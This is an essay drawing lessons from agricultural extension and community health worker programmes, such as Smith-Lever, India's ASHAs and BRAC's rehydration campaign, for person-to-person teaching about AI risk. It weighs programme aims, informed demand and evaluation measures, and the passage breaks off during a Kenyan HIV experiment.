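# Lessons from agricultural extension and community health workers for public understanding of AI risk

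## What extension agents and community health workers do, and how AI risk differs from their subjects

Agricultural extension is the organised teaching of practical, research-based knowledge to people outside schools and universities, primarily farmers. Extension agents are paid to do this teaching through visits, meetings and demonstrations. Community health workers have short training and give basic care and health advice, usually in the communities they come from. Governments have relied on both for decades, and economists and epidemiologists have studied both closely, so they are an obvious source of lessons for anyone who wants to explain artificial intelligence (AI) to the public face to face. Hardly anyone has tested person-to-person teaching about the risks of AI as carefully. Any lessons for AI are therefore inferences, and their reliability depends on how closely AI risk resembles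 the subjects these workers teach.

### Demonstration farms and county agents

In 1903 Seaman Knapp of the US Department of Agriculture wanted Southern farmers to change how they grew their crops. He persuaded Walter Porter, a farmer near Terrell, Texas, to plant part of his land by the recommended methods, while local businessmen put up a fund to cover any loss. Porter made money, and his neighbours could see how. As the boll weevil, a beetle that destroys cotton, spread across Texas, the Department hired agents to set up similar demonstrations on other farms, and by 1906 Smith County had its own agent. That year the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in Alabama, began sending a wagon of tools and exhibits to farmers who would never come to its campus.

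Congress made this work permanent with the Smith-Lever Act of 1914. The Act made partners of the Department of Agriculture and the land-grant universities (state colleges the federal government had endowed to teach farming and mechanics), and state laws later let counties join as a third legal partner. Mississippi State University Extension's *Smith-Lever Act* gives the text as it stood in December 1985, which defines extension as instruction and practical demonstrations for people who do not attend the colleges. States must match federal money, and the Secretary of Agriculture must approve each college's plan of work before the college receives funds. Colleges may not spend the money on buildings or their ordinary courses. The original subjects were agriculture and home economics. By 1985 Congress had added solar energy and rural energy, so there is a precedent for adding a new technology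 to the subjects extension covers.

The American service has since shrunk and broadened. It employed about 17,700 professional staff at its peak in 1979, and the states planned for about 13,100 in 2024. The federal share of its funding fell from 42% to under 18% over roughly the same period. Farming and natural resources took up about 40% of staff time from 2007 to 2018, and the rest included youth clubs, nutrition and community development.

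After the Second World War, American advisers and newly independent governments carried the model to poorer countries. India began a national programme of village extension in 1952. From the 1970s the World Bank paid for Training and Visit, which put agents on a fixed fortnightly timetable. From 1989 Indonesia ran farmer field schools, season-long group courses in which farmers study a field together. India now relies heavily on village women it trains to advise their neighbours. Press Information Bureau's *Rural Prosperity* (2026) counts 191,000 of these *Krishi Sakhis* ("farming friends").

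### From barefoot doctors to national programmes

China built the first health workforce of this kind on a national scale. From the late 1960s it gave farmers a few months of medical training and sent them back to their villages, where they treated common illnesses, vaccinated children and taught hygiene while still working in the fields. The press called them barefoot doctors, and they numbered more than a million by the mid-1970s. The collective farms paid them, so most of the scheme ended when China dismantled the collectives in the early 1980s.

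In 1978 governments meeting at Alma-Ata, in Soviet Kazakhstan, adopted basic care close to home as the goal of health policy and gave community health workers a place in it. According to the World Health Organization, these workers should belong to the communities they serve, be chosen by those communities and answer to them, and have shorter training than professionals (as cited in Garg, Dewangan and colleagues, 2022, *Assessing the time use and payments of multipurpose community health workers*).

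India has the largest programme. It began in 2005 and has more than 1.04 million Accredited Social Health Activists, or ASHAs, according to a government factsheet reported in IANS's *Over 10.40 lakh ASHAs, 10.58 lakh Anganwadi workers strengthening rural institutions* (2026) (a lakh is 100,000). About nine in ten work in rural areas, according to September 2025 figures in the National Health Mission's *Executive Summary*. An ASHA is a woman who lives in the village, has normally finished eighth grade and gets 23 days of training over a year. She makes six home visits after a birth and five more to each child between 3 and 15 months old, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India's Health Transformation* (2026). She also refers sick people, brings children to vaccination sessions and runs surveys.

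The factsheet that gives the number of ASHAs also lists 56,727 village workers who teach financial literacy through awareness campaigns. Of all the cadres in these countries, they probably teach the subject closest to AI literacy, because part of their job is to explain an unfamiliar system that people have to deal with anyway.

Ethiopia started its Health Extension Program in 2003, taking the name and much of the method from agricultural extension. Ethiopia's Ministry of Health (2025) counted over 42,000 health extension workers in 2023/24, in a country with one physician for about 5,800 people. They are salaried government staff. *Insights to optimizing health extension workers' time use and efficiency in Ethiopia* (Godana, Alemayehu and colleagues, 2025) describes the programme's premise that households with the right knowledge and skills can take responsibility for their own health. The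 workers also create "model families", who might build a latrine from local materials to show their neighbours that it can be done, much as Porter's field did for farmers.

Brazil had 280,483 community health agents in May 2025, according to Vieira, a health ministry director, in *O Protagonismo do Agente Comunitário de Saúde na APS*. They work in family health teams alongside doctors and nurses, a model that follows the Alma-Ata guidelines (Morosini, Fonseca and Vieira-Meyer, *Agentes Comunitarias na Estrategia Saude da Familia*, 2026). Their work centres on home visits, and official guidance makes them responsible for spotting risks in the community as well as monitoring health and prevention (SVSA, *Diretriz Nacional para Atuação Integrada dos Agentes de Combate às Endemias*, 2025).

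### How much of the week is teaching

Ethiopian community health workers spend rather little of their time on health education. On paper, they spend two days a week at the health post, two visiting homes and one on campaigns such as vaccination. Workers and supervisors interviewed by Godana and colleagues said the job also included collecting insurance premiums, attending political meetings and helping with taxes. The balance has also shifted over time. *Community health extension program of Ethiopia, 2003–2018*, a review, reports that workers in a 2008 study put 75% of their time into health education and environmental health in the community, while a 2014 study found them in the community for only 37% of their time. Researchers who observed workers in 2017 found that they spent 12.8% of their working time on health education or services and 25% waiting for clients.

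Indian studies show a similar pattern. Garg and colleagues interviewed 660 rural and 406 urban workers in the state of Chhattisgarh in November 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic. Rural workers worked 25.3 hours a week and urban ones 34.8, in a job that the government treats as part-time volunteering. Rural workers spent 4.3 hours a week on health education and 6.0 on collecting data and reporting. Each served about 361 people, which works out to about 37 minutes of health education per person per year. In another Indian study, *Bringing Greater Precision to Interactions Between Community Health Workers and Households*, ASHAs spent 24% of their maternal and child health time on home visits, 29% on paperwork and 34% on accompanying women to hospital.

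Most of these hours are the workers' own estimates, which may run high. In *Interplaying role of healthcare activist and homemaker*, Kawade, Gore and colleagues (2021) surveyed 67 ASHAs in Pune district, whose most common answer was 12 to 20 hours a week, with 20 to 40 household visits. A supervisor estimated 6 to 9 hours, but may have left out irregular tasks. A planner who adds AI risk to an existing workforce's duties is asking for part of those 37 minutes. Getting more time than that means paying for new workers or dropping some of the existing duties.

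### From research to household

Both kinds of work follow the same steps. Researchers establish a finding, such as that a child with diarrhoea who drinks a solution of salts and sugar is much less likely to die. Specialists reduce it to a message that a tired parent can remember and follow. A trained messenger takes the message to the household, which decides whether to act on it. Finally, someone should tell the researchers what happened, including problems such as packets running out or mothers mixing the solution too strong.

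Each link can fail on its own. *Social Security for ASHA Workers in Kerala* (2025), from India's Ministry of Health and Family Welfare, explains that India trains ASHAs through a cascade, in which national trainers teach state trainers, who teach district and block trainers. A cascade reaches a million people at low cost, but the message can be lost or distorted at every step. Plenty of data flows back up, but it consists largely of case counts, surveys and records of visits, and a mother's view that the advice was wrong is harder to record.

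That weakness matters more for AI than it did for crops. In farming, feedback improves the advice, but if the aim is to give citizens a say over AI, the main purpose of feedback is to change what developers and regulators do. An AI programme that only passed information down to the public would inform people without giving them any more influence.

### Why so much of the evidence comes from trials

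Time-use surveys and interviews show what workers do, but not whether it helps. Comparing farmers who had visits with those who didn't is misleading, because agents tend to visit farmers who are already doing well, and keen farmers seek agents out. The visited farmers will usually have better harvests whether or not the visits did anything. Good rain can also make a programme look more effective than it is.

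The standard remedy is the cluster-randomised trial, in which researchers assign whole villages or districts to the programme or to a comparison group by chance. Assigning villages works better than assigning individuals because neighbours share advice, which could reach the comparison group. Governments can rarely start a programme everywhere at once, so some places usually have to wait anyway, and choosing the first ones by lottery seems fair. The outcomes can also be counted, such as sacks of maize, vaccinated children and deaths. In Tanzania, health workers with nine months' training went into villages in three rural districts as part of a randomised trial of their effect on child survival. Tani, Stone and colleagues (2016), in *A time-use study of community health worker service activities*, then followed 30 of them for five days each to find out what services the villages were actually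 getting.

Trials also have limits, because many test a small, well-run version of a programme for a year or two, and they favour countable outcomes. A trial of AI teaching could measure what people know afterwards, or how many fall for a staged scam, but it would be much harder to measure whether they oversee AI any better.

### Four ways in which AI risk is a different subject

AI literacy is the knowledge and skill to understand, use and judge AI systems. Official definitions differ on how much of it concerns governing those systems, and current programmes differ accordingly. AI risk is harm that AI may cause, from present harms such as fraud to disputed ones such as humans losing control of advanced AI. Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose systems and their successors. Democratic oversight means that citizens and their representatives can see and question how companies and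 governments develop and use AI, and can change or stop it.

A farmer who learns to space maize properly keeps the extra maize. If public pressure leads a government to withdraw a harmful AI system, people who never came to a meeting benefit as much as those who organised it, so each person has a reason to leave the effort to others. The difference is one of degree, since latrines and vaccines also protect the neighbours, and some AI lessons, such as how to recognise a cloned voice on the telephone, benefit the person who learns them. The closest either field comes to oversight may be the work of Chhattisgarh's health workers, who call meetings and visit officials about drinking water, food programmes and violence against women. Rural workers spent 2.9 hours a week on this, and about 65% of that time was unpaid. People will therefore do such work, but it is less clear that they would do it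 for a subject as remote from daily life as AI policy.

**What people can see.** Porter's neighbours could see his crop at harvest, and a parent can see a child recover from diarrhoea within days. Prevention is harder to teach because the reward is an illness that never comes, and much of AI risk is harder still. Someone whose loan application an algorithm has wrongly rejected may never learn that an algorithm was involved. Nobody can demonstrate loss of control over advanced AI, if it is a real danger, the way a farmer can demonstrate a crop. The listener has to rely on the messenger's word, so choosing the wrong messenger does more harm.

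Most of the advice that extension agents and health workers gave was settled when they taught it, so planners could reasonably measure success by adoption, meaning how many people started to use the seed or the vaccine. Some of what they taught did prove wrong. For years, doctors in several countries advised parents to lay babies on their fronts, which raises the risk of cot death. Advice about AI risk is much less settled. Some leading researchers think advanced AI could lead to human extinction, while others think this is far-fetched and a distraction from harms that are already here. A programme that counted how many people came to share one of these views would be measuring persuasion. A fairer target is informed demand, which means that people want, refuse or set conditions on a technology because they understand what it does and what its risks are.

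Farmers can plant a good maize variety for years, and advice on washing hands does not go out of date, but AI companies replace their leading models within months. The Chhattisgarh programme gives its workers a seven-day residential course once a year. That is generous for the field, but someone trained on that schedule to teach the public about AI would still be out of date for much of the time. The problem is worst for lessons about what the systems can and cannot do. Lessons about which office takes complaints, or about ringing a relative back on a known number before sending money, should stay useful for longer, and they are also easier to pass down a training cascade intact.

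## Deciding what the programme is for

Trainers would say they teach AI literacy whether they help a shopkeeper set up a chatbot, show pensioners how to check that the voice on the telephone really belongs to their grandson, or explain to residents how their council uses software to screen benefit claims. These are different aims. Knapp had a single aim that the farmers shared, which was to grow more. An AI programme has to settle its aim early, because the aim determines whom the trainers visit, what they say in the few minutes they get, and what counts as failure.

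### Three possible aims

One aim is for more people and businesses to use AI. Someone who can't afford a lawyer can ask a chatbot to explain a legal letter, and a small firm can use AI for paperwork that a large firm gives to a whole department. Lund and Teel (2026), in *AI Literacy*, criticise most current teaching on the subject but accept that these tools put legal, medical and financial knowledge within reach of people with modest means. They add that users with more education, and those who can pay for the best models, gain the most, which is a reason to help everyone else catch up. People also have a reason to attend lessons because they keep the benefit, as a farmer keeps the extra maize. However, AI companies already spend heavily on winning users, so public money probably does more good when it pays for lessons that no company has a reason to teach.

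Safer personal use is a more modest goal. It covers scams that use cloned voices or fake investment sites, as well as mistakes like trusting a chatbot on the dose of a medicine. Here too the benefit goes to the learner, and researchers can test the lessons with a staged scam. But safe habits only protect people from scams and their own mistakes, so they don't help a job applicant whose CV an algorithm has rejected.

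Protecting that applicant takes rules, and the programme's remaining aim is to help citizens judge and influence how companies and governments develop and use AI. In the United States, much of the rule-making now happens in the states. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI and that 18 of these had published reports. They coded all 18 reports and found that the committees stressed benefits over risks in every sector and tended to treat the risks briefly and vaguely. Surveys they cite show that most of the public is more concerned than optimistic about AI. People are unlikely to press a committee to give the risks more attention if they don't know that it exists.

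This aim motivates individuals least, for the reasons given in the previous section. Voters need some grasp of what is at stake to judge policy, as they do to judge budgets they could never draft, so the fact that their representatives can hire experts is not a strong objection. A more serious one is that teaching people to influence policy can slide into telling them which policy to want.

Some lessons serve all three aims, such as what AI systems tend to get wrong. But a health worker or extension agent has little time with each person, so time spent on one aim often leaves less for the others. The aims also conflict when a resident takes the course, thinks it over and decides not to use the product. A programme meant to increase use has failed with her, while one meant to improve her judgement may have succeeded, depending on her reasons.

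### Informed demand and a Zambian water experiment

Counting users or objectors can't measure informed demand, because people can make the same choice for good or bad reasons. A farmer who turns down a hybrid seed because it needs fertiliser she can't afford shows informed demand. A farmer who turns it down because of a rumour that it poisons cattle does not, and neither does one who buys it because he likes the extension agent. With AI, a patient might show informed demand by letting the doctor use software that writes up the consultation, on condition that the clinic deletes the recording.

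Ashraf, Jack and Kamenica (2013), in *Information and subsidies*, ran an experiment that shows the difficulty. In August and September 2007, six marketers went door to door in Lusaka, Zambia, and offered 487 households a choice. A household could buy one bottle of Clorin, a water purifier that over 90% of the households had used before, at its normal price of 800 kwacha (about 20 US cents). It could also buy one bottle of a purifier that the researchers had imported from Uganda or Kenya instead, or buy nothing.

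The researchers randomly varied the price of the imported bottle, from zero to 1,200 kwacha in steps of 100, and what marketers told households about it. Marketers told about half the households that it had the same ingredients as Clorin in a stronger concentration, and let them inspect the bottles. They told the other households little more than that nobody else was selling it in Zambia.

Information alone made little difference to sales. Of the informed households, 37% bought the imported purifier, against 32% of the others, a gap that could easily be chance. But informed households responded more to price cuts. Each cut of 100 kwacha raised the share who bought by 5.4 percentage points among informed households and by 3.4 points among the rest. The effect was about 60% larger for informed households, though the difference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance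 (p = 0.055).

When the imported bottle cost more than Clorin, 16 of 75 uninformed households bought it, but only 7 of 76 informed ones did. When it cost 300 kwacha or less, 38 of 75 uninformed households bought it, compared with 46 of 73 informed ones. Ashraf and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that people who know nothing about a product judge its quality by its price. One customer remarked that a "free one can't be good". Informed households knew the product was a stronger Clorin, so they had no reason to pay extra for it or to distrust a low price.

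The information did not lead more households to treat their water, since the additional buyers at low prices had switched from Clorin. This is unsurprising, since the marketers compared two bottles and did not talk about the dangers of untreated water. The experiment therefore can't show whether information persuades people to take a hazard seriously. It also covered one product and one purchase, with only 17 to 19 households in each combination of price and information.

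The information seems to have led some households to refuse a bad deal and others to accept a good one, so an evaluator who only counted buyers would have concluded that it did almost nothing. To detect informed demand for AI, a programme's evaluator has to offer people both good and bad deals and see whether they can tell them apart.

### What current programmes aim at

The law scholar Frazier (2025) has already proposed using agricultural extension as a model for AI. *A Smith-Lever Act for the AI Age* calls on Congress to create an "AI Extension" at public universities to help small businesses, which can't pay staff to keep up with the technology. Frazier is mainly interested in adoption, though his extension staff would also warn owners about relying on AI too much, teach them to spot companies that exaggerate what their tools can do, and explain how a hiring tool trained on unrepresentative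 data can favour the wrong applicants. This would build informed demand among buyers, but Frazier does not propose teaching the applicants how to challenge the tool.

A year later the US government took up part of the idea. In March 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which mostly funds research, invited proposals for a programme to speed up AI "readiness and adoption". According to NSF's *TechAccess* (2026), it will fund up to 56 coordination hubs, one for each state and territory and the District of Columbia. Each will receive $1 million a year for three years and possibly a fourth, for a total of $168 million to $224 million if all 56 are funded. NSF also expects to pay a national coordinator up to $3 million a year for up to five years.

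The Department of Agriculture is a partner whose role is to connect the hubs to the land-grant universities and to Cooperative Extension, which the Smith-Lever Act created. The hubs are supposed to coordinate training and leave most of the delivery to others. A million dollars might pay for ten people in a whole state, so the public will often encounter the programme, and whatever aim NSF sets for it, through an extension agent or a small-business adviser.

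NSF defines being "AI-Ready" as being able to understand, apply and create with AI, and its approach to literacy starts with two questions, "Why AI?" and "When AI?" The answer to the second question can be "not for this", but the measures of success leave much less room for that answer. Hubs must report how many people they trained, how many small businesses and government bodies they assisted, the hours or dollars saved "through AI adoption", and various counts of meetings and advisers. A town whose clerk examined a product and sensibly turned it down would count, at best, as one more government body assisted. However, NSF lets hubs add their own measures. Full proposals for the second round, which will fund 20 hubs, are due on 15 January 2027, so applicants can still propose a measure that counts well-reasoned refusals.

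NSF also tells hubs to draw on the AI Literacy Framework, which the U.S. Department of Labor (2026) issued on 13 February as voluntary guidance for job centres, colleges and other training providers. The Department defines literacy as the competencies people need to "use and evaluate AI technologies responsibly", with a focus on generative AI, according to Campus Technology's *U.S. Department of Labor Defines 5 Key Areas of AI Literacy* (2026). The framework also covers protecting sensitive information and accountability for results. But its purpose is to prepare people for work, and the Department ties it to the administration's plans for reindustrialisation. Megan Baird, who runs the Department's apprenticeship office, said that every employee would need some AI literacy "for adoption to happen", as quoted in GovCIO Media & Research's *New DOL Framework Prepares Workers for Human-AI Collaboration*.

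The European Union has a legal duty instead of a grant programme, and it weakened that duty in July 2026. Article 4 of the EU's AI Act had required companies that supply AI systems, and organisations that use them, to ensure that their staff were AI-literate. The European Commission proposed to drop this obligation and have itself and the member states encourage literacy instead. The European Parliament refused in March 2026 and kept the duty in a softer form, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Suppliers and users must now take measures to support their staff's literacy. They don't have to bring anyone up to a particular level, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The reason given in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) is that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and burdened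 smaller firms in particular.

Even the stricter version had covered the clerk who operates a hiring system but not the applicant it rejects. Parliament's negotiating position went further and would have had the Commission and member states support literacy "within society and the wider population", according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The recital explaining the final text refers to helping suppliers and users, although it suggests drawing on competence frameworks written for citizens and schools.

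So the American measures aim mostly at more use and partly at safer use, while the European one aims at competent staff. Lund and Teel think this pattern is general. They compared the Labor Department's framework with one from UNESCO, one from Penn State University, and a joint one from the European Commission and the OECD. They found that none dealt substantively with taking part in governance, not even the more ambitious ones, such as the joint framework, which calls on learners to be "ethical stewards" of AI. Lund and Teel instead propose three dimensions of literacy: using AI for one's own purposes, questioning the assumptions behind its answers, and participating in its governance.

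Their argument is conceptual, and they have not tested a course built on it. Their explanation for the omission is also shaky. They say it reflects the interests of the institutions that write the curricula, typically those that build AI systems, but a labour ministry, a university, a UN agency and two intergovernmental bodies are not AI vendors. (Some companies do fund their own courses, which the section on funders covers.) A simpler explanation is that each body wrote about the people it is responsible for, such as workers or pupils. None of them is responsible for teaching adults as citizens, which is the job closest to what this kind of programme could do.

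### What people know and fear

Programmes that promote AI use start with an audience that has doubts. Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that half of US adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, while one in ten was more excited than concerned. Younger people, men and the better educated tend to be more positive about AI in nearly every field, according to the review *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025). Community health workers spend much of their time with mothers at home, so if they taught people about AI, they would probably meet more wariness than the survey average.

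Ignorance may not explain the wariness. In the seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025), people who knew less about AI were mostly more receptive to it. Many people expect the opposite. Of 301 people surveyed online for the paper, 64% said that those who know more about AI want to use it more, and all 36 senior executives surveyed at a European insurance company would have aimed AI products at the more knowledgeable customers.

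In one study, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and then rated how willing they would be to use a chatbot to write four assignments. The typical student got 18 questions right. Each additional correct answer was associated with a willingness rating about 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale, so a student with ten more correct answers would rate their willingness about half a point lower. The same tendency appeared among 1,006 people chosen to represent the US population, and across 27 countries.

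Tully and colleagues attribute this to wonder. People who know little about AI are more likely to find it magical when it does something that seems to need human feeling or humour. This draws them in, even though they fear AI more than better-informed people do and rate it as less capable and less ethical. For tasks that don't seem to need human qualities, the pattern reversed in the last study, and people who knew more were keener on AI.

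*AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth* (Inouzhe Valdes, 2026) reanalyses data from one of the seven studies, in which 401 people reported their actual use of five kinds of AI tool. The overall link held up. But for writing assistants such as ChatGPT it was weak, and its statistical significance depended on which other factors the analysis adjusted for. The link was strong for image generators, website builders and other tools that 65% to 78% of the sample had never used. People one standard deviation higher in AI knowledge had about a third lower odds of having tried one of those. So people who knew less about AI had tried more unfamiliar products, which is a narrower finding than a general liking for AI.

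None of these studies included any teaching. They compare people who already differ in how much they know about AI, and who may differ in many other ways, so they can't show that a course would make people use AI less. Tully and colleagues nonetheless raise that possibility in *Those Who Know Less About AI are More Likely to Adopt It* (2025), a summary for marketers, and advise educators to increase understanding without "eroding the excitement" that leads people to try new technology.

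That advice makes sense only if the aim is to increase use. If people are excited because they think a chatbot has feelings, a programme for informed demand should be willing to lose that excitement. A funder who expects one course to produce both understanding and adoption should decide in advance which matters more when they conflict.

### Whether knowledge changes minds

Some researchers would say this teaching is beside the point. Science communication researchers have long disputed what critics call the deficit model, the belief that people are hostile to a technology because they lack knowledge and that teaching them will win them over. In 2008, Nick Allum and colleagues pooled nearly 200 surveys from 40 countries and found that people who knew more science were only slightly more favourable towards it. In 2012, Dan Kahan and colleagues reported that, among about 1,500 Americans surveyed,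 cultural divisions over climate change were greatest among the most scientifically literate. If AI becomes a partisan subject, a course might only give each side better arguments.

The best-known case against the deficit model comes from farming. In 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl nuclear accident reached the hills of Cumbria in northern England, and the government restricted the sale of sheep. Its scientists expected the restrictions to last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted until 2012. The scientists had assumed that radioactive caesium would behave as it does in clay, but the hills are peaty and their soil keeps passing caesium to the grass. The sociologist Brian Wynne interviewed the farmers and found that they distrusted official advice for sensible reasons, including the experts' disregard for the farmers' knowledge of their own land and flocks, so more facts from the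 same experts would not have helped.

The evidence on AI itself is mixed. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* cites research suggesting that people with more computer literacy see algorithms as fairer, and that literacy may make people readier to accept and adopt AI. The first finding is consistent with what Tully and colleagues found, but the second is not. In *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a statistical study of European attitudes, support for legal requirements depended largely on whether respondents thought existing EU rules went far enough, and only indirectly on their politics. People who were interested in AI and sought information about it were more aware of those rules. That is mildly encouraging for teaching citizens about regulation, although people who seek out information differ from people who receive a visit.

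The objection is strong against a programme that teaches people in order to make them enthusiastic or alarmed about AI. It is much weaker against one that aims for informed demand, because that doesn't require attitudes to change. Knowledge can also change what people do without changing their general outlook. When households in Bangladesh learned that their own well contained arsenic, many switched to another.

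Two parts of the objection still hold. Trainers need a way to learn from the people they teach, and the scientists in Cumbria did not learn from the farmers they advised. Facts also do little for people who have no way to use them. Information mattered in Lusaka when the price was low enough for people to act on it, and what someone learns about AI policy will matter if there is an office or a meeting where they can use it to make a difference.

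### Outcomes to look for

A programme meant to help citizens oversee advanced AI has to aim mainly at giving them influence over how others use it. Teaching safer personal use is a good way to start, because it gives people a reason of their own to come, and a lesson about cloned voices leads naturally to the question of who should be preventing them. Funders can leave the aim of increasing use mostly to AI companies and programmes such as NSF's. Whichever aim a funder picks, evaluators should also measure it in a comparison group, using a result they can observe without asking people whether they feel better informed.

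If the aim is more use of AI:

- how many people still use a tool six months later, for a task they chose themselves
- hours or money saved, after subtracting the time spent correcting mistakes
- how many people tried a tool and dropped it, and why

If the aim is safer personal use:

- how many people send money or give out personal details in a staged scam, to which they agreed in advance
- how many answer a genuine call normally, since someone who distrusts every call would also pass the scam test
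- how many check a chatbot's wrong answer before acting on it

If the aim is a capacity to judge and influence how AI is governed:

- how many people, given one sound and one unsound plan for using AI in a local service, accept the sound one and reject or set conditions on the other, with reasons that fit the facts
- how many can name the office that would handle a complaint about an automated decision
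- questions, complaints and consultation responses that people submit in their own words, and the replies they get
- decisions that an official or company changed or explained as a result

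## Deciding what to teach about uncertain risks

A health worker in Chhattisgarh has about 37 minutes a year to teach each person she serves, and someone explaining AI at a county meeting may have 20 minutes. Whoever plans the teaching has to leave out nearly everything that experts know. The best-documented example of this is a Bangladeshi campaign against diarrhoea, which taught mothers a short message and checked that they remembered it. The campaign's own evaluator then found that most families seldom acted on the message.

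### Seven points about diarrhoea

Around 1980, diarrhoea caused up to 30% of infant and child deaths in Bangladesh, largely by draining the body of water and salt. Drinking a solution of sugar and salts replaces both. The World Health Organization wanted families to mix the solution from ready-made packets. Cash (2021), in *Using Oral Rehydration Therapy (ORT) in the Community*, explains that the packets suited rural Bangladesh badly because a mother had to read the instructions, own a litre container and live near a supply. Fewer than 5% of women could read.

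BRAC, a Bangladeshi charity, decided to teach mothers to make the solution from table salt (*lobon*) and unrefined brown sugar (*gur*), which they had at home. Its researchers found that a three-finger pinch of salt and two scoops of *gur* in just under half a litre of water came close enough to the standard formula.

According to Cash, BRAC cut the message from 17 points to ten. *Evaluation of the Oral Therapy Extension Program* (Bhatia, Cash and Cornaz, 1983) reprints the ten, which cover what diarrhoea is, how it spreads, how to make the solution, how much to give, when the solution is dangerous, when to see a doctor and what the patient should eat. Women teachers went from house to house and spent 20 to 25 minutes with one mother in each. At the end, the teacher watched the mother make the solution. The teacher also scratched a line on one of the mother's pots to mark the right amount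 of water.

BRAC kept changing its message as it learned what mothers got wrong or forgot. Chowdhury (1986), in *Evaluation of a Community Based Oral Rehydration Programme in Rural Bangladesh*, reports that some mothers swapped the numbers in the recipe, using two pinches of salt and one scoop of *gur* instead of one pinch and two scoops. Too much salt can kill a child, so BRAC changed the recipe to one pinch of salt and one fistful of *gur*, making both numbers the same. Mothers also struggled to remember how diarrhoea spreads, and BRAC dropped that point because nobody needs it to treat a sick child. It merged some of the remaining points and ended up with seven.

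Even the list of seven points held more than seven pieces of advice. In the 1983 wording, the single point on prevention covers tube-well water, boiling, rotten food, flies, washing hands and keeping the breast clean. The teachers' pay kept them focused on the most important point, making the solution. About a month after the teacher's visit, a monitor called on roughly one household in ten, asked the mother to recite the points and watched her make the solution. In the pilot, the teacher earned 4 taka (about 27 US cents) for a mother who knew all ten points, 2 taka for one who knew seven to nine and 1 taka for one who knew fewer. The teacher earned nothing if the mother could not make the solution, however many points the mother could recite.

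In the pilot, 87% of the solutions that monitors collected were safe and effective, and fewer than 1% were dangerously salty. BRAC later sacked several monitors, so some of its routine figures may be too favourable, although small independent checks agreed with them. The national programme began in July 1980, and its first phase reached 2.5 million households for about $1.8 million, or roughly 72 cents each. By 1990 the teachers had visited 12 million households. Chowdhury, Karim and colleagues (1991), in *Oral rehydration therapy*, put the number of mothers taught at more than 13 million.

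### Why mothers who knew the recipe did not use it

Chowdhury's 1986 study is more useful because Chowdhury worked for BRAC and had reason to report a success. In late 1984, interviewers asked nearly 6,900 households which members had had diarrhoea in the past two weeks and what the family had done about it. In areas that BRAC had taught two years earlier, families had used the rehydration solution in 4% of cases. In areas taught one year earlier, the figure was 8%, or 10% where the teaching team had stayed for six months. For severe watery diarrhoea, the figures were much higher, at 26%, 32% and 52% respectively.

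Part of the gap exists because about a third of the cases the survey counted were dysentery, which seldom needs the solution, and many others were mild. Chowdhury had also found other reasons during two months in a village before the survey.

Villagers recognised four separate illnesses where doctors saw one: loose stools in babies, which they blamed on mothers' milk; loose stools from overeating; dysentery; and a severe watery kind. They called only the last "diarrhoea", and it made up about 5% of cases. BRAC's teachers had used that word, so mothers sensibly saved the rehydration solution for an illness they rarely saw. One woman said the teachers had told them to drink it for diarrhoea or cholera, and that the village had neither.

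Many homes also had no *gur*, and nobody had told mothers that ordinary sugar would do. Local practitioners praised the solution to the researchers but gave their patients capsules and drips, which they could charge for. Chowdhury thought the programme's greatest failure was its lack of credibility, since strangers had brought the method and nobody living in the village promoted it.

Skills also faded. In the areas taught more recently, nearly 4% of solutions were dangerously salty one month after the lesson, compared with 18% in the survey about a year after the lesson.

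BRAC responded to most of this. Mosites, Hackleman and colleagues (2012), in *Bangladesh ORS Case Study*, report that BRAC told mothers they could use other sugars, held meetings for men at mosques, taught children in school and began to educate village doctors. The list of points also changed. The version Cash gives opens with the villagers' own names for the different illnesses, which the 1983 wording left out.

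Evaluators disagree about how well BRAC's lessons on making rehydration fluid at home worked. One study that Mosites and colleagues cite found that only 25% of mothers could make an effective solution a few years after the lesson, while a BRAC study found that up to 70% still could after as long as 12 years. Cash reports that families eventually treated about half of all diarrhea cases, and 82% of severe ones, with some kind of rehydration fluid. Those figures include packets, which companies were advertising heavily by then, so they can't be attributed entirely to BRAC's teaching. *Bangladesh* (Billah, Raihana and colleagues, 2019) reports that officials had worried the homemade mixture was unreliable and that the country moved to packets.

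The mistake over the word "diarrhoea" is probably the most relevant one for someone planning to teach about AI. Many people may take "AI" to mean a chatbot, and could sit through a good talk on AI without connecting it to the software that scores their benefit claim. Before writing anything, the planner can easily check this by asking 20 residents which of ten everyday systems they would call AI.

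### Detail that people can use

A message can also fail by giving too much or too little detail. The arsenic that led households in Bangladesh to change wells occurs naturally in the ground, and its level varies so much over short distances that a safe well can stand beside a very unsafe one. Testers therefore had to check each well, which they labelled safe or unsafe.

*Can information alone change behavior?* (Madajewicz et al., 2007) found that an "unsafe" arsenic test result raised a household's chance of changing wells within a year by 37 percentage points. Those who changed spent 15 times as long fetching water as before, so they took the warning seriously. Families with only general information about arsenic did not change wells. Arsenic levels were unrelated to the kind of family that owned the well, so the test result is the most likely cause of the difference.

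The label is the same for a well slightly over the arsenic limit as for one many times over it. Bennear, Tarozzi and colleagues (2013), in *Impact of a randomized controlled trial in arsenic risk communication*, tested a richer spoken message, which added that the danger rises with the level of arsenic. According to J-PAL, a research centre that promotes randomised trials, the experiment covered 43 villages. Households that heard the richer message were, if anything, slightly less likely to change wells, and the estimate was precise enough to rule out a large gain. In theory, the added information could encourage a family with no safe well nearby to move to a less dangerous one, or a family whose well is just over the limit to stay put. J-PAL suggests showing each well's arsenic level on its metal plate instead, where people could consult it after the visitor has gone.

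Giving pupils more detail about HIV risk worked very well in Kenya. The official school curriculum urged them to abstain from sex until marriage and did not tell girls which partners were more likely to have the virus. The economist Pascaline Dupas ran an experiment in 328 primary schools. In about half of them, teachers were trained in the official curriculum. In 71 schools, chosen at random, a visitor spent 40 minutes with the oldest pupils, showed a short film about a girl and an older man, and wrote infection rates by age and sex on the blackboard. The rates were far higher for adult men than for teenage boys.

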